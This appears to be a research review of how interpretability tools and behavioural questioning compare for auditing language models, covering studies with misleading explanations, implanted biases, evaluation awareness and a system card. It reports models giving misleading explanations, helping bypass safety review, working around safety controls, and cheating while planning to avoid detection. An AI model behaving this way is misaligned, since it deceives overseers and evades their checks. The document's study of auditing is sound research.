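- Misleading models learned to cite a different rule that shares no fields with the real one. The model in the illustration would say that it considered whether the user was authorised.

Every investigator saw the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, and had to predict its answers to 90 more. One investigator also saw the model's explanations, and others each saw the output of one internal tool on the same ten inputs. The same two language models did the reasoning for every investigator, one to infer the rule and the other to apply it. Since the number of questions was equal, an investigator with an internal tool couldn't score higher simply by asking more.

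| Information in addition to the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanation was faithful, reading it worked best. When the explanation was missing or misleading, the only internal methods that helped were the gradient method and relevance patching (RelP). The gradient method calculates how much the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if each field's input vectors changed slightly. RelP also scores how much each field contributes to the decision. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing (which tries to map the steps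 of a computation) made no reliable difference.

The advantage was larger for identifying which fields mattered. On a 0-to-100 scale that penalises both missing fields and wrongly named ones, RelP scored 78.4 without explanations, compared with 61.6 for the ten answers alone. Much of this advantage didn't carry over to the predictions because the investigators still had to work out the thresholds, such as whether the risk cut-off was 70 or 50.

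Zhong and colleagues also examined what each tool's scores depend on. For the logit lens, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation, and whether that field affected the decision added only 2%. For RelP, the first factor explained 3% and the second added 56%. The logit lens was mostly detecting what the input was about. A model can represent information without using it, and the researchers could measure this difference because they knew which fields the model used.

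In the misleading condition, a program with no access to the model's internals did about as well as RelP, the best internal method, by making better use of the same ten answers. The researchers wrote the program as a check. It searches for simple decision rules consistent with the ten answers and takes a vote among them, though it was given the form of the rule. It scored 78.5% in the misleading condition, compared with 78.7% for RelP, and 77.1% without explanations.

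The misleading condition is also a weaker test of the internal tools than it sounds, because the investigators with those tools never saw the false explanations. We don't know whether an investigator who had read them could still reach the right answer with RelP.

A gradient estimates what the model would do if a field changed, so it gives an investigator much the same information as changing the field and asking again. The investigator couldn't do that in this experiment because the ten inputs were chosen at random. RelP beat the answers alone by about 10 points when the investigator saw three answers, and the lead narrowed as the number of answers grew. The method should therefore be most useful when an auditor can ask only a few questions or can't choose the inputs.

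### Models that state their bias in their reasoning

The *Pando* researchers decided how honest each model's explanations would be, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did not control this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions so that a patient's sex, age or race would wrongly influence the answer, such as by choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The training covered only the final choice, so any reasoning the models wrote when asked to think step by step came from the original model.

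An investigator saw ten biased answers and then had 15 turns to question the model, with each use of an internal tool taking two turns. Across 163 models, questioning alone tended to succeed more often when the model's written reasoning explicitly used the bias more often (rank correlation 0.79). This makes sense, since an investigator can identify most of the bias just by reading "because the patient is Asian, a lower dose is safer."

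The correlation supports the concern about elicitation, but the 163 models aren't independent cases, because they share three biases and one original model. The investigators found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between the biases. A correlation calculated within each bias would be more convincing.

The benefit of internal tools also depended on the bias. All three tools (honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and a relative of the logit lens) helped with race, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

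Wang and colleagues also found that the training method can damage a model. They tested 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned to answer without explanations. The models' general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original's, and they scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. One wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision. Some models in the "no explanation" condition may therefore have lost the ability to explain their decisions, whereas an auditor would more often face a working assistant that could explain itself but doesn't.

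Retraining the 80 models on the same rules with preference pairs repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. But there is no simple way to correct for damage. Among the medical models, the method related to the logit lens revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the sex bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40).

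Moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model was a partial remedy. In one model with the age bias, keeping 80% of the weight change left the bias about as strong as before, but keeping 60% or less reduced it below the level the researchers required. The cosine between a model's weight change and a known harmful one ignores the size of the change, so it couldn't distinguish 80% from 60%.

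### Explaining behaviour that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied ordinary models rather than models with implanted tendencies. They ran these models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model looked for unexpected behaviour, edited each prompt that produced it in 5 to 15 ways, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

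In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function invoked as randomNum(10, 2), whose two parameters are named "max" and "min". The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. After the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made the error once in 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused it.

In another case, more closely related to values, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. Investigators traced this to a line in the system prompt telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". The behaviour was dishonest towards the company, so a list of value words would associate the instruction with the wrong behaviour. Only editing the prompt revealed the instruction's effect.

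The researchers used these experiments to test three internal tools on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in words. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The investigator could call a tool up to five times.

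None of the tools improved the predictions overall. Replacing the investigator with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't help, and neither did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings. The tools improved some predictions but misled the investigator on others. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's outputs contained an explicit statement of the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

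This fits the *Pando* result. In both studies, tools that describe the content of activations failed to identify which part of the input determined the answer. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradients, and they excluded steering and other interventions because these come too close to running the experiment whose result the investigator has to predict. Their finding therefore applies only to reading activations. They also kept only behaviours that a clean edit could explain, and an auditor who can make such an edit doesn't need the tool.

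Questioning a model also has limits. The researchers trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved, even on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. But Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did when both were trained on the same data about Qwen, and Qwen likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour. The models had apparently learned from the examples how such models behave, and there was no sign that they could access their own internal states.

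### Implanted tendencies and ordinary values

Some internal tools helped in the auditing experiments on implanted tendencies but not in those on natural behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. After narrow training, a concept that keeps appearing in the activations but not in the prompt can reveal the tendency. When a prompt's wording causes a behaviour, the relevant concept is already in the conversation, so the investigator learns nothing new by finding it in the activations.

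Values from ordinary training could resemble either case. A model that generally puts users' autonomy first might carry that concern into conversations that don't mention autonomy, where it could stand out in a tool's output. But ordinary training teaches many values at once, over many kinds of conversation, and a strong concern for autonomy may look normal for an assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose tendencies emerge more diffusely.

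Another reason to doubt the document-trained models as stand-ins is that they learned facts about a character called PRISM-4 and act accordingly when told that they are PRISM-4. Auditors may need to recover a description of the character to find the tendency, but a model that acquired a value through preference training might not have one.

Failures on artificial cases are still informative. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that can't find a short rule over ten labelled fields is unlikely to succeed on a harder case. That is reasonable if the tool fails on an undamaged model, but some of their models were damaged, which weakens the argument as it applies to the logit lens in particular. When a tool does find an implanted tendency, more evidence is needed before assuming it would also work on ordinary values.

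An intermediate test would use a value change produced by ordinary training, such as Olmo's shifts in caution, rather than one implanted for an audit. Researchers could give investigators the weights from two of Olmo's training stages without saying which requests the model responded to differently, and compare how well the investigators predict the measured shifts in behaviour with and without internal tools.

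### How a laboratory uses both kinds of evidence

Developers have to judge models whose values nobody knows in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, relies mainly on behaviour. In automated test conversations, the model showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5 but less than Claude Mythos 5. It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. In monitored use, it sometimes worked around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked.

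The assessment uses its analysis of the model's internals to help check how reliable its other evidence is. This analysis takes up about four of the 49 pages on alignment. One reason to doubt behavioural tests is that a model may recognise them as tests and behave differently.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes figures on this from the card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. An investigator with internal tools reviewed transcripts of the behavioural tests, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected an awareness of being tested to a particular choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

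These figures are a good reason to be less confident in the behavioural results, but they don't show how to correct those results. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its real behaviour is worse than its score. But a model could also take more risks in a test because it believes nothing real is at stake, which would lower its score. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

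The scores also depend on a step that Karvonen and colleagues found to be weak. A tool can detect that a model is thinking about tests without establishing that the thought shaped a choice. Anthropic's tools may be better than the public versions, but these transcripts have no known right answer to check the tools against. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises another concern about Anthropic's methods, that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

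Anthropic also uses internal tools to investigate particular incidents. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the tool's descriptions of its activations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. Only the cheating was visible in the model's behaviour. If the descriptions are accurate, they give the developer important information about the model's disposition that a count of cheating incidents would not provide.

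*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that investigators using these autoencoders beat the baselines at auditing a misaligned model, even without access to the model's training data. This controlled test gives some support for the tool, but the model's misalignment was implanted. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published examples of the tool explaining a model's behaviour and found that Claude Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone.

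Researchers still have to check which guesses are correct. In one of the four examples, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The tool helped researchers find the cause in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The faulty data gave them evidence that didn't require trusting the model's answers or a description of its activations.
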